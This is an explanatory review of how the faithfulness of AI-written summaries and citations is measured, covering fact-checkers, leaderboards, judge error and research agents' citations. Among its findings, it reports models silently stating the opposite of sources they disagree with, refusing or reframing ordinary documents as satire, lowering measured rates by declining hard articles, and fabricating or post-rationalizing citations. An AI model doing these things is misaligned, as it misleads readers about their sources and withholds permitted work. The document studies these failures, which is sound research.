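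Combining verdicts on individual claims into a verdict on each summary makes the errors larger. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 percentage points.

### From FactCC to MiniCheck

Before 2020, automatic metrics mostly counted the words that a summary shared with its source. FactCC (2020), a model trained to check facts, did better than word counts, according to *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026). To train such models, researchers created errors by swapping names or pronouns in correct sentences. SummaC (2022) reused existing entailment models, and AlignScore (2023) is a single model trained on several related tasks.

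Tang and colleagues argued that these checkers overlooked individual facts within a sentence and struggled with evidence spread over several sentences. Labeled examples of real errors were too scarce to train on, so the team used GPT-4 to help make artificial ones.

One method of generating labeled examples starts with a claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. If the fact is "an Oakland firm repaired the bridge", one sentence might say that Company X repaired the bridge, and the other that Company X is based in Oakland. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other documents that each omit one sentence and usually don't support it. The same claim therefore appears as both supported and unsupported, and a checker must look for every piece of evidence to label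 both cases correctly.

The other method starts from a real document, so the text is less artificial. GPT-4 summarizes each third of the document in a sentence. The researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 judge which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

Tang and colleagues combined the 14,000 examples these methods produced with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They used them to train MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. Splitting sentences into atomic facts before checking them was unnecessary.

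### Checkers in 2026

Several companies have since released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. They are very cheap because they don't write any text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of them, TypeSafe's Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Both had to judge from the document alone, so true claims that it didn't support counted as unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same (73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra), but Astra cost 187 times as much.

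The two made different mistakes, however. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Astra accepted 28. Astra is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to catch additions. It may also have more room to improve, since it did no reasoning on most claims in this setup.

In this sample, Jev's confidence was not much of a guide to where it had gone wrong. Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims where Jev's confidence was lowest to Astra for a second opinion and got 74.1% at about a third of the cost of using Astra for everything. But sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well.

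Small models can also improve by reasoning before they answer. ThinknCheck, a model with one billion parameters, writes a short explanation and then a verdict. It reached 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4% of a MiniCheck model seven times its size. A version trained to give only the verdict got 57.5%. However, Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on the benchmark's development examples, which exposed it to the style of each dataset. Its score isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, which tests systems without such training. SciFact offers a fairer comparison because its scientific claims weren't part of the training. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% on it, and MiniCheck scored 50.0%.

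Along with its verdict, InFi-Checker returns the relevant source sentences, the type of error, an explanation and a correction, so the reader can see what is wrong with a claim. Its six error types include wrong entities, reversed cause and effect, and additions from outside the source. It classified 91% to 92% correctly, averaged over these types and correct claims and depending on the base model, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The same automatic pipeline produced the training and test errors, which probably accounts for much of that lead. On FRANK, an older benchmark from outside the pipeline, the version built on Qwen scored 77.2% at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones, and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

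Another approach is to combine several judges. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system of the same name, sold by Hobbs and Hinson's company, that checks every claim with two commercial decision models. It adds a frontier language model unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, and it counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three agree. The system averaged 79.5%, about two points better than either decision model alone, but on a sample of claims it was statistically indistinguishable from the frontier model alone. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at 1/64 of the price.

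### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

Most of these scores come from LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built from ten existing datasets. Its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Each example has a source, a claim and a human label of supported or unsupported. The test set has 29,320 claims. A system's score is the average of its balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

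The table's last column shows the range of balanced accuracy among the six systems with the highest published averages, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded them in mid-November 2026.

| Dataset | Text | Claims | Unsupported | Top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Multi-sentence news summaries | 558 | 10% | 64–68% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 76–79% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Dialogue summaries | 726 | 24% | 72–75% |
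| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Dialogue summaries | 772 | 19% | 80–84% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and descriptions of data | 16,371 | 8% | 87–91% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 83–89% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59–61% |
| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers | 1,088 | 27% | 71–79% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Models' answers, with evidence found afterwards | 1,566 | 76% | 77–81% |
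| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 89–92% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their citations | 358 | 69% | 83–87% |

The leading system, Bespoke Labs' Nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. GauntletScore scored slightly higher at 79.51%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the top few systems means little. The top five published systems were all decision models and scored within a point of one another.

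The top score has risen only about two points since 2024, when Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B led with 77.4%. Language models have improved a lot since then, which suggests that something other than the checkers' ability is limiting the scores.

### How much of the ceiling is label noise?

Wrong labels are one likely cause, and balanced accuracy is very sensitive to them. Suppose a source supports 80 of 100 claims, but annotators mistakenly mark five of those 80 as unsupported. A perfect checker accepts all 75 claims labeled "supported" but rejects only 20 of the 25 labeled "unsupported". The five wrong labels lower its balanced accuracy from 100% to (100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%.

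The review by Seo and colleagues suggests that labeling errors of this kind are common in ExpertQA, where checkers do little better than guessing. They sampled 100 of its claims, half labeled supported and half unsupported, and after review counted 57 as supported, 29 as unsupported and 14 as debatable. The labels in REVEAL, where checkers score about 90%, changed less, to 48 supported, 42 unsupported and 10 debatable. But the labels in TofuEval-MediaSum changed about as much as ExpertQA's, to 56 supported, 31 unsupported and 13 debatable. The top systems still score 72% to 75% there, so label noise can't be the only thing that makes ExpertQA hard.

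Across all 14 of Seo and colleagues' benchmarks, correcting the labels and removing debatable claims raised the checkers' macro F1, which also gives both labels equal weight, by 8 to 13 points. If the same held for LLM-AggreFact, bad labels would account for roughly half of the gap between 79.5% and 100%. That estimate is probably too high, because the reviewers looked only at claims where at least one model had disagreed with the label. They therefore missed any wrong labels that every model agreed with, which would have inflated the scores. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their 16% rate of bad labels to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

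Some of the difficulty comes from forcing checkers to give a yes-or-no answer. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), GPT-4 judged dialogue summaries that people had rated for consistency on a five-point scale. It accepted 2% of the summaries with an average rating of 1.5, 46% of those rated 3.5, and 88% of those rated 5. No checker can be reliably right about the middle group, because people don't agree on the answer.

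### One flag in four

The two commercial decision models in GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson don't name, keep about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones when tested alone. If one of them checked 100 claims, 5 of which were unsupported, it would catch about 3.4 of the unsupported claims (5 × 0.67) and wrongly flag about 10.5 supported ones (95 × 0.11). Only about one in four of its flags would be correct.

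The proportion depends heavily on how many claims were unsupported to begin with:

| Unsupported claims before checking | Flags that are right | Unsupported claims among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 8.5% |

As the summarizing model improves, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. Failing a summary for a single flag would be unworkable here, because a summary with ten supported claims would have only a 31% chance (0.89 to the tenth power) of passing if errors were independent.

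Results on summaries also differ from the averages. On TofuEval-MediaSum, one of the two models accepted 98% of the supported claims but caught only 47% of the unsupported ones. If 5 in 100 claims were unsupported, about half of its flags would be right. On AggreFact-CNN, it caught 37% of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 58% there, often by checking a long summary one sentence at a time, which makes a single wrong detail easier to find. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so both of those figures are rough.

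### What a pass certifies

When a checker accepts a claim, the source probably supports it. The probability depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the summarizing model adds unsupported claims. In the example where 5% of all claims are unsupported, 1.9% of the accepted claims are. Agreement between checkers can give stronger assurance. When both of GauntletScore's decision models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they did so for only a fifth of the claims.

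These error rates apply only to text like the test data. Godbole and Jia found that the same checker could overestimate the number of unsupported claims on one dataset and underestimate it on another, and that nobody could have predicted which. They recommend checking a sample by hand before using a checker on a new kind of text. The sample may need to be large. Estimating a catch rate of about 67% to within ten points requires around 85 unsupported claims, and if only 5% of claims are unsupported, finding them means labeling about 1,700 claims. Leaderboards that use checkers to compare summarizing models, such as HHEM and FaithJudge, face the same problem.

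Even a perfect checker can't show where a claim came from when the model's memory and the source agree. It compares only the source and the claim, which are the same whether the model read the bridge's opening year or recalled it. A checker can help in such cases only as part of an edited-source test. A correct rejection is more informative. If the note doesn't support "1.7 miles", the model either misread the note or got the figure from somewhere else.

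## How often do current models add material when told not to?

Hobbs and Hinson report that, as of 22 October 2026, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a widely used summarization leaderboard. The rate is the share of summaries that an entailment checker rejected when the prompt told the model to use only the article. Other benchmarks use different documents, judges and rules for failure, and sometimes rank the same models in the opposite order.

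### Vectara's leaderboard

The leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation. Its original dataset had 1,000 mostly short articles, and by 2025 the leading models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. It classes about half of them as highly complex, including a page on boot settings from a processor's reference manual.

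In the prompt, the model is instructed to use only the information in the passage, not to infer, and not to use its internal knowledge. The summary may be at most 20% as long as the original. If the model can't summarize the text, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so.

HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), an entailment checker that Vectara also sells, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. A summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarized, so refusals don't affect the rate directly. A separate column accounts for them as the answer rate.

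This rate counts contradictions as well as additions, and it doesn't separate true additions from false ones. If HHEM detected both, a summary that gave the Golden Gate Bridge's correct length from memory would count the same as one that invented an early finish. The prompt may also be stricter than the checker. Its instruction "Do not infer" rules out calculated figures such as the bridge's $7.3 million, but HHEM was trained on labeled examples, and the annotators may have accepted that kind of step.

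When the new dataset launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. In the October 2026 figures, newer models were still not consistently better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than that of the newest model from any of the four companies. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

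Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers, because high rates help sell HHEM and its tool for correcting hallucinations. That doesn't show the rates are too high, but outsiders can't check the verdicts because the articles are private. The best public evidence of HHEM's accuracy is for a small open version, HHEM-2.1-Open. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, written largely by Vectara researchers, it averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries from four datasets. The average is 70.1% without FaithBench, whose articles the researchers chose partly because HHEM disagreed with other detectors about them. The commercial version that now scores the leaderboard may be more accurate.

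### From summaries to claims

A rate of 12% sounds as though one statement in eight is wrong, but it refers to whole summaries. If a summary contains *n* claims, and each is unsupported with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 claims and an error rate of 1% per claim, *R* is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five claims it would be 4.9%, and with 40 it would be 33%. Conversely, if every summary on Vectara's leaderboard had 20 claims, rates of 6.5% and 19.2% per summary would correspond to about 0.3% and 1.1% per claim.

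Real errors probably aren't independent. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. Errors scattered at random would affect about 18 summaries, but if the model badly misread two articles and made ten errors in each summary, only two would be affected. When errors cluster like this, estimating the per-claim rate from the per-summary rate as if errors were independent gives too low a figure.

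The conversion is also harder because HHEM scores each summary as a whole. One unsupported claim in a long, otherwise accurate summary might not bring the score below 0.5, so the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim could be higher than the published rate. It could also be lower if HHEM gives scores below 0.5 to many summaries that have no unsupported claims.

The rate that matters depends on how someone uses the summary. The per-claim rate matters to a journalist who takes one figure from it, while a lawyer who files the whole summary needs every claim to be right.

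### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark fails a response for a single unsupported claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, FACTS Grounding v2, which keeps the first version's prompts but changes the judges. The benchmark has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a person's written request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The tasks include summarizing, answering questions and rewriting.

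Some of the prompts are public and the rest are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs all the evaluations. A model's score is the average of its results on the public and private sets.

Scoring has two stages:

1. **Grounding.** Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge the response separately. A judge passes it only if every claim either has support in the prompt or doesn't need any.
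2. **Eligibility.** The same two models judge whether the response deals with the request. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and the model answers only that the company faced challenges, the answer may be fully grounded, but it is ineligible and counts as a failure.

The final score averages the two judges' results. The eligibility stage prevents a model from doing well by being vague, which Vectara's rate allows. It also means the share of failures isn't a hallucination rate, because some failed responses contain nothing unsupported.

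In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-4.1 45.6% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. The margins of error are two to three points. All of these models now have successors.

Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had also rated. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts:

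| Judge | Grounded responses it passed | Ungrounded responses it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |

People passed 79% of these test responses, while the two judges passed 70% on average. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never strayed from its documents would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. But the error rates probably vary between models. At those same rates, a model with no grounded responses would still score about 42% because of the judges' mistakes, and o3 scored less than that. Either many of o3's responses were ineligible or the judges were stricter with it than with the test responses. A later section covers how to correct a measured rate for judge error.

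Using judges from two companies is meant to limit models' tendency to favor their own outputs. It doesn't remove the problem, because both judges are also among the models being tested, and they ranked second and third.

### How much depends on the judge?

FaithJudge, also from Vectara, adds human-annotated examples to what the judge, a language model, is given. Along with the article and the new summary, the judge sees other models' summaries of the same article, on which people have marked the hallucinated passages, labeled each problem and identified the relevant parts of the source. The judge can use these examples to look for similar mistakes in the new summary and to see what annotators counted as a hallucination.

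The o3-mini judge reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench when it was given the other nine annotated summaries of each article, compared with 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. With more of these examples, it caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms.

However, FaithJudge often accepts additions that are true. It accepted 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst problem annotators had labeled "benign", so its rate probably misses many of the violations that matter here.

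It also works only on sources that people have already annotated. The leaderboard has 511 of them, 72 from FaithBench and 439 from RAGTruth. Only 150 of the RAGTruth sources are articles to summarize. The others test question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The leaderboard excludes RAGTruth sources on which none of the annotated models had made a mistake, so its rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary documents. The mix of tasks also affects the rates. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst overall rate of 12 models (28.4%), mostly because it failed on half of the business descriptions. On RAGTruth's articles it had 19 bad summaries out of 150, slightly fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 22.

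*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* directly tests how much the rate depends on the judge. Three models each responded to all 511 sources, then each judged all the responses using the FaithJudge method.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
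| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

o3-mini's hallucination rate was either 5.7% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. That difference is as wide as the spread among the newest models on Vectara's leaderboard. The ranking was more stable, since all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last, but three models are too few to show that rankings generally hold up across judges.

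With more models, the ranking also changes. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. When every type of annotator label counted as a hallucination, FaithJudge ordered six pairs differently from the annotators, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 22. The comparison favors FaithJudge because it judged the same summaries the annotators had labeled, while the HHEM ranking came from Vectara's own, larger set of articles.

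The better choice between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 has a slightly lower hallucination rate on Vectara's current leaderboard (5.6% against 7.0%). The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a higher rate for GPT-4.1 on FaithJudge (11.9% against 6.7%), and GPT-4.1 trails Gemini by almost 29 points on FACTS Grounding. These benchmarks also use different documents and tasks, so differences between the judges don't explain the whole reversal.

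### Do reasoning models do worse?

Vectara's results from November 2025 seemed to show that reasoning makes models less faithful. The models it singled out for hallucination rates above 10% were all "thinking" models, while the model with the lowest rate was small and cheap. A plausible explanation is that reasoning about a topic gives a model more material of its own to add to the summary.

The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On FACTS Grounding, o3 scored nine points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, but GPT-5 scored 24 points above it. On FaithJudge, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a rate of 9.8%, lower than GPT-4.1's. Even on Vectara's leaderboard, reasoning can't explain why Gemini 4 Argon has a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both are reasoning models.

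Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on eight datasets, from news and dialogue to novels and scientific tables. They gave all four models a plain request for a summary, and also tested GPT-4.1 with eight more elaborate procedures, such as planning the summary first or revising a draft repeatedly. GPT-5 was the most faithful on average according to two older entailment checkers, SummaC and AlignScore. o1 and o3 were also more faithful than GPT-4.1 was when it used the elaborate procedures. Those procedures often made the summaries more like the human-written references but less faithful to the source. With the plain request, GPT-4.1 did well on both similarity to the references and faithfulness.

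This result means that automatic checkers give conflicting results on whether GPT-5 is unusually faithful or unusually unfaithful. It is far from conclusive, because these checkers are weak. In the comparison that included HHEM, the larger version of AlignScore averaged only 58.3% balanced accuracy on whole summaries.

Several other differences between models could produce Vectara's pattern:

A longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and every claim had the same chance of being wrong, Gemini 4 Argon's summaries would need about 2.2 times as many claims as GPT-4.1's for length alone to explain their rates of 12.1% and 5.6%. The model at 19.2% would need 3.7 times as many claims as GPT-4.1. The 20% length cap leaves room for differences of that size on long articles. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which allows a rough check, but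 a proper test would compare errors per claim on the same articles.

A reasoning model may be more likely to infer something by combining facts, which breaks Vectara's prompt even when many readers would accept the result. Models have less need to do this on FACTS Grounding, because the people who wrote its requests avoided tasks that needed mathematical or logical reasoning. This might explain why some reasoning models look better on that benchmark. To find out, annotators would have to label the rejected summaries twice, once with inference allowed and once without.

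**Refusals.** A model can lower its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard by declining to summarize the hardest articles. Suppose a model answers 95% of the time, the minimum for the chart of top models in Vectara's announcement, and 5.6% of its summaries are hallucinated. If it would have hallucinated on every article it declined, including those articles would raise its rate to 10.3%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that even a small difference in answer rates can matter. FaithJudge avoids the problem by counting invalid responses as hallucinated.

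Checkers often reject heavy paraphrase, so a model that rewords more could get a higher measured rate of added material without adding anything. Human labels for a random sample of each model's summaries would distinguish these false flags from real additions.

Varying how much a single model reasons gives better evidence than comparing different models, which also differ in other ways. Yuan and Zhang found that giving a reasoning model a larger thinking budget didn't reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning models are less faithful, but it gives no reason to expect more thinking to help.

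The result can also depend on whether one checks the model's reasoning or its final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models answering questions from a given text make more unsupported statements in their reasoning than in their final answers. A model can therefore reach a correct answer through steps that the text doesn't support. Vectara's prompt asks only for the summary, and its rate doesn't cover the reasoning behind it.

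### Sources that a model disbelieves

Reasoning reduces faithfulness more when the source makes a claim that the model takes to be false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, though the model may add a clearly separate disclaimer.

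All the models were less faithful to the documents they disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32 percentage points, and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting claims faithfully. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in the same family. The gap was 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Llama 3.1 70B.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the summary, Llama 3.1 70B's faithfulness on the conflicting documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. Claude's fell to 10.3%, largely because it often presented the source as satire, fiction or a thought experiment. It also did this to many documents it agreed with, and reported only 42.4% of those faithfully. These models reasoned because the prompt told them to, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason before every answer.

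Some of these failures add nothing new to the summary. Refusals count as failures here, and Claude refused 46.6% of the time when asked directly for a summary of documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar topics. Other models changed the claim without saying so. Tulu 3 70B, an open model with versions released from several stages of training, reported 90.9% of the conflicting claims on such topics faithfully after its first stage of instruction training. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it reported only 36.3% faithfully, and in 46.9% of cases its summary stated the opposite of the source with no sign of the change.

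Zahraei and colleagues argue that standard faithfulness benchmarks miss this because their sources are benign. Vectara's original dataset, for example, left out articles with objectionable content because models might have refused to summarize them.

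## What do a summary's citations prove?

A citation shows the reader where to check a claim. If a model cites a passage for everything it writes, the reader can compare each claim with a few sentences instead of searching all the permitted sources. Citations are less reliable as evidence that the model got the claim from the cited passage, though many readers will assume it did. How reliable they are for this depends partly on whether the citation came before, during or after the writing.

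### Before, during or after

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes three ways to produce citations. In generative citation, the model writes the text and the citations together. In post-hoc citation, a search program or another model looks for passages that match the finished text. In attribution-first methods, the model selects its evidence and then writes from it.

A citation added after a sentence is written is no evidence that the sentence came from the cited passage. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), an early version of ChatGPT answered questions without any documents in its prompt, and a search program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. On average, the attached passages fully supported 26.7% of an answer's sentences, even though the model had not been shown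 those passages. When the model had five passages in its prompt and cited them as it wrote, the figure was 73.6%. The answers were almost equally accurate under both methods.

Generative citation is not a record of what the model used, though it looks more like one. When a citation follows a sentence, the model has already written the claim, so the citation may be post-rationalized. The next section covers how researchers measure post-rationalization.

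Choosing the evidence before writing ties the text more closely to the passages, but the model can still add material from memory.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterward on four datasets. Post-hoc methods provided citations for more of the text, but generation-time citations were more precise. Someone who wants every sentence cited may therefore prefer post-hoc citation, which reveals less about where the text came from.

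### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard measures of citation quality come from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built. They rely on an entailment checker φ, which applies the "according to" test automatically. It returns 1 if a set of passages supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement *sᵢ*, usually a sentence, and the set *Cᵢ* of passages it cites:

- recall(*sᵢ*) = 1 if *Cᵢ* is not empty and φ(*Cᵢ*, *sᵢ*) = 1, and otherwise 0
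- a citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *sᵢ*) = 0 and φ(*Cᵢ* without *c*, *sᵢ*) = 1
- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*sᵢ*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0

Citation recall is an average over statements, and citation precision is an average over citations. A citation is irrelevant only if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations still support the statement without it. Redundant citations therefore don't lower precision as long as each one supports the statement on its own.

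Suppose the permitted sources are the note about the Golden Gate Bridge (A) and a document saying that an Oakland firm replaced steel under its roadway (B). A model writes:

> Repairs to the Golden Gate Bridge cost $6.4 million (A, B). An Oakland firm replaced steel under the roadway of the bridge, which opened in 1937 (A, B). The bridge is 1.7 miles long.

| Sentence | Do the cited documents support it? | Recall | Precision |
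|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cost | Yes, A does alone | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Oakland firm and opening year | Yes, but only together | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Length | It cites none | 0 | No citations to score |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). If the model had left out the unnecessary citation to B in the first sentence, precision would be 3/3. Every citation would then be correct, but the summary would still contain an unsupported addition.

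A model even gets higher precision by leaving such additions uncited. If the model had cited A for the bridge's length, its precision would have fallen from 100% back to 75%, while its recall would have stayed the same.

Recall detects a problem but doesn't show what it is. An uncited sentence saying that inspections cost $900,000 would also score 0, although A supports it. To determine whether a sentence is missing a citation or adds something unsupported, an evaluator has to check it against all the permitted sources.

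The checker's verdicts matched human ones for 85.1% of the recall judgments and 77.6% of the precision judgments. The match is worse when a system uses the checker to choose its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one dataset, that raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

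Uncited text can make up most of a document. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model on a laptop wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Depending on the setup, between 51% and 64% of its sentences had no citation, and the faithfulness score excluded them. Automatic repairs raised that score by dropping or reattaching citations on weak claims, but the repairs didn't improve a combined score that also counted how many of the relevant papers the brief cited.

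Larger current models leave much less uncited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well nine models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. By the strictest count, 47.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation, compared with 97.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-5 mini. Nearly all the quotes from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini passed a check that they appeared verbatim in the source. A quote can pass that check without supporting the claim it is cited for. For example, a genuine quote about the bridge's opening would not support a claim about its length.

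### Do research agents' citations hold up?

A research agent is a system that searches for documents, reads them and writes a cited report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program without a language model split each report into sentences and matched them with their citations. If several uncited sentences came before a citation, it applied the citation to all of them. The researchers then fetched each cited page and asked three questions:

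1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

A language model judged topic and facts. Onweller and colleagues call the facts measure "factual accuracy", but it is closer to a measure of whether the cited page supports the sentence, because a sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention its facts or leaves them uncertain. A true sentence with the wrong citation therefore fails.

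| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Opening a few links and finding pages on the right topic shows little about whether those pages support the report. With GPT-5.4, almost every link led to a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the citations supported the facts. Broken links can be more common elsewhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, and that support scores overestimate reliability if they assume every address exists.

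Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The share of citations that supported their facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop between 2 and 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

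Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that needed two pages together could fail on both. Such a sentence would pass under ALCE, which joins the cited passages before checking. Agents that search more probably write more such sentences. The figures for two calls may also be rough, since such short searches leave little to cite. Still, Claude's much smaller drop suggests that the models differ in how well they handle many sources.

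### Which part of the agent made the mistake?

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass notes to one another. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Some systems add a planner, or a reporter that drafts chapters. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at any of these handovers.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace mistakes by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received. For every sentence, a language model does the following:

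1. It collects all the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

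When a sentence in the final report lacks a supporting citation, the method starts with the agent that wrote the report and works backwards until it finds an error. On 50 test sentences, its labels matched the human annotators' agreed labels 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues applied it to three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Their results distinguish missing citations from unsupported claims, which recall alone can't do. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes one error per failed sentence.

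| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations among errors | Sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | About 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | About 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | About 88% |

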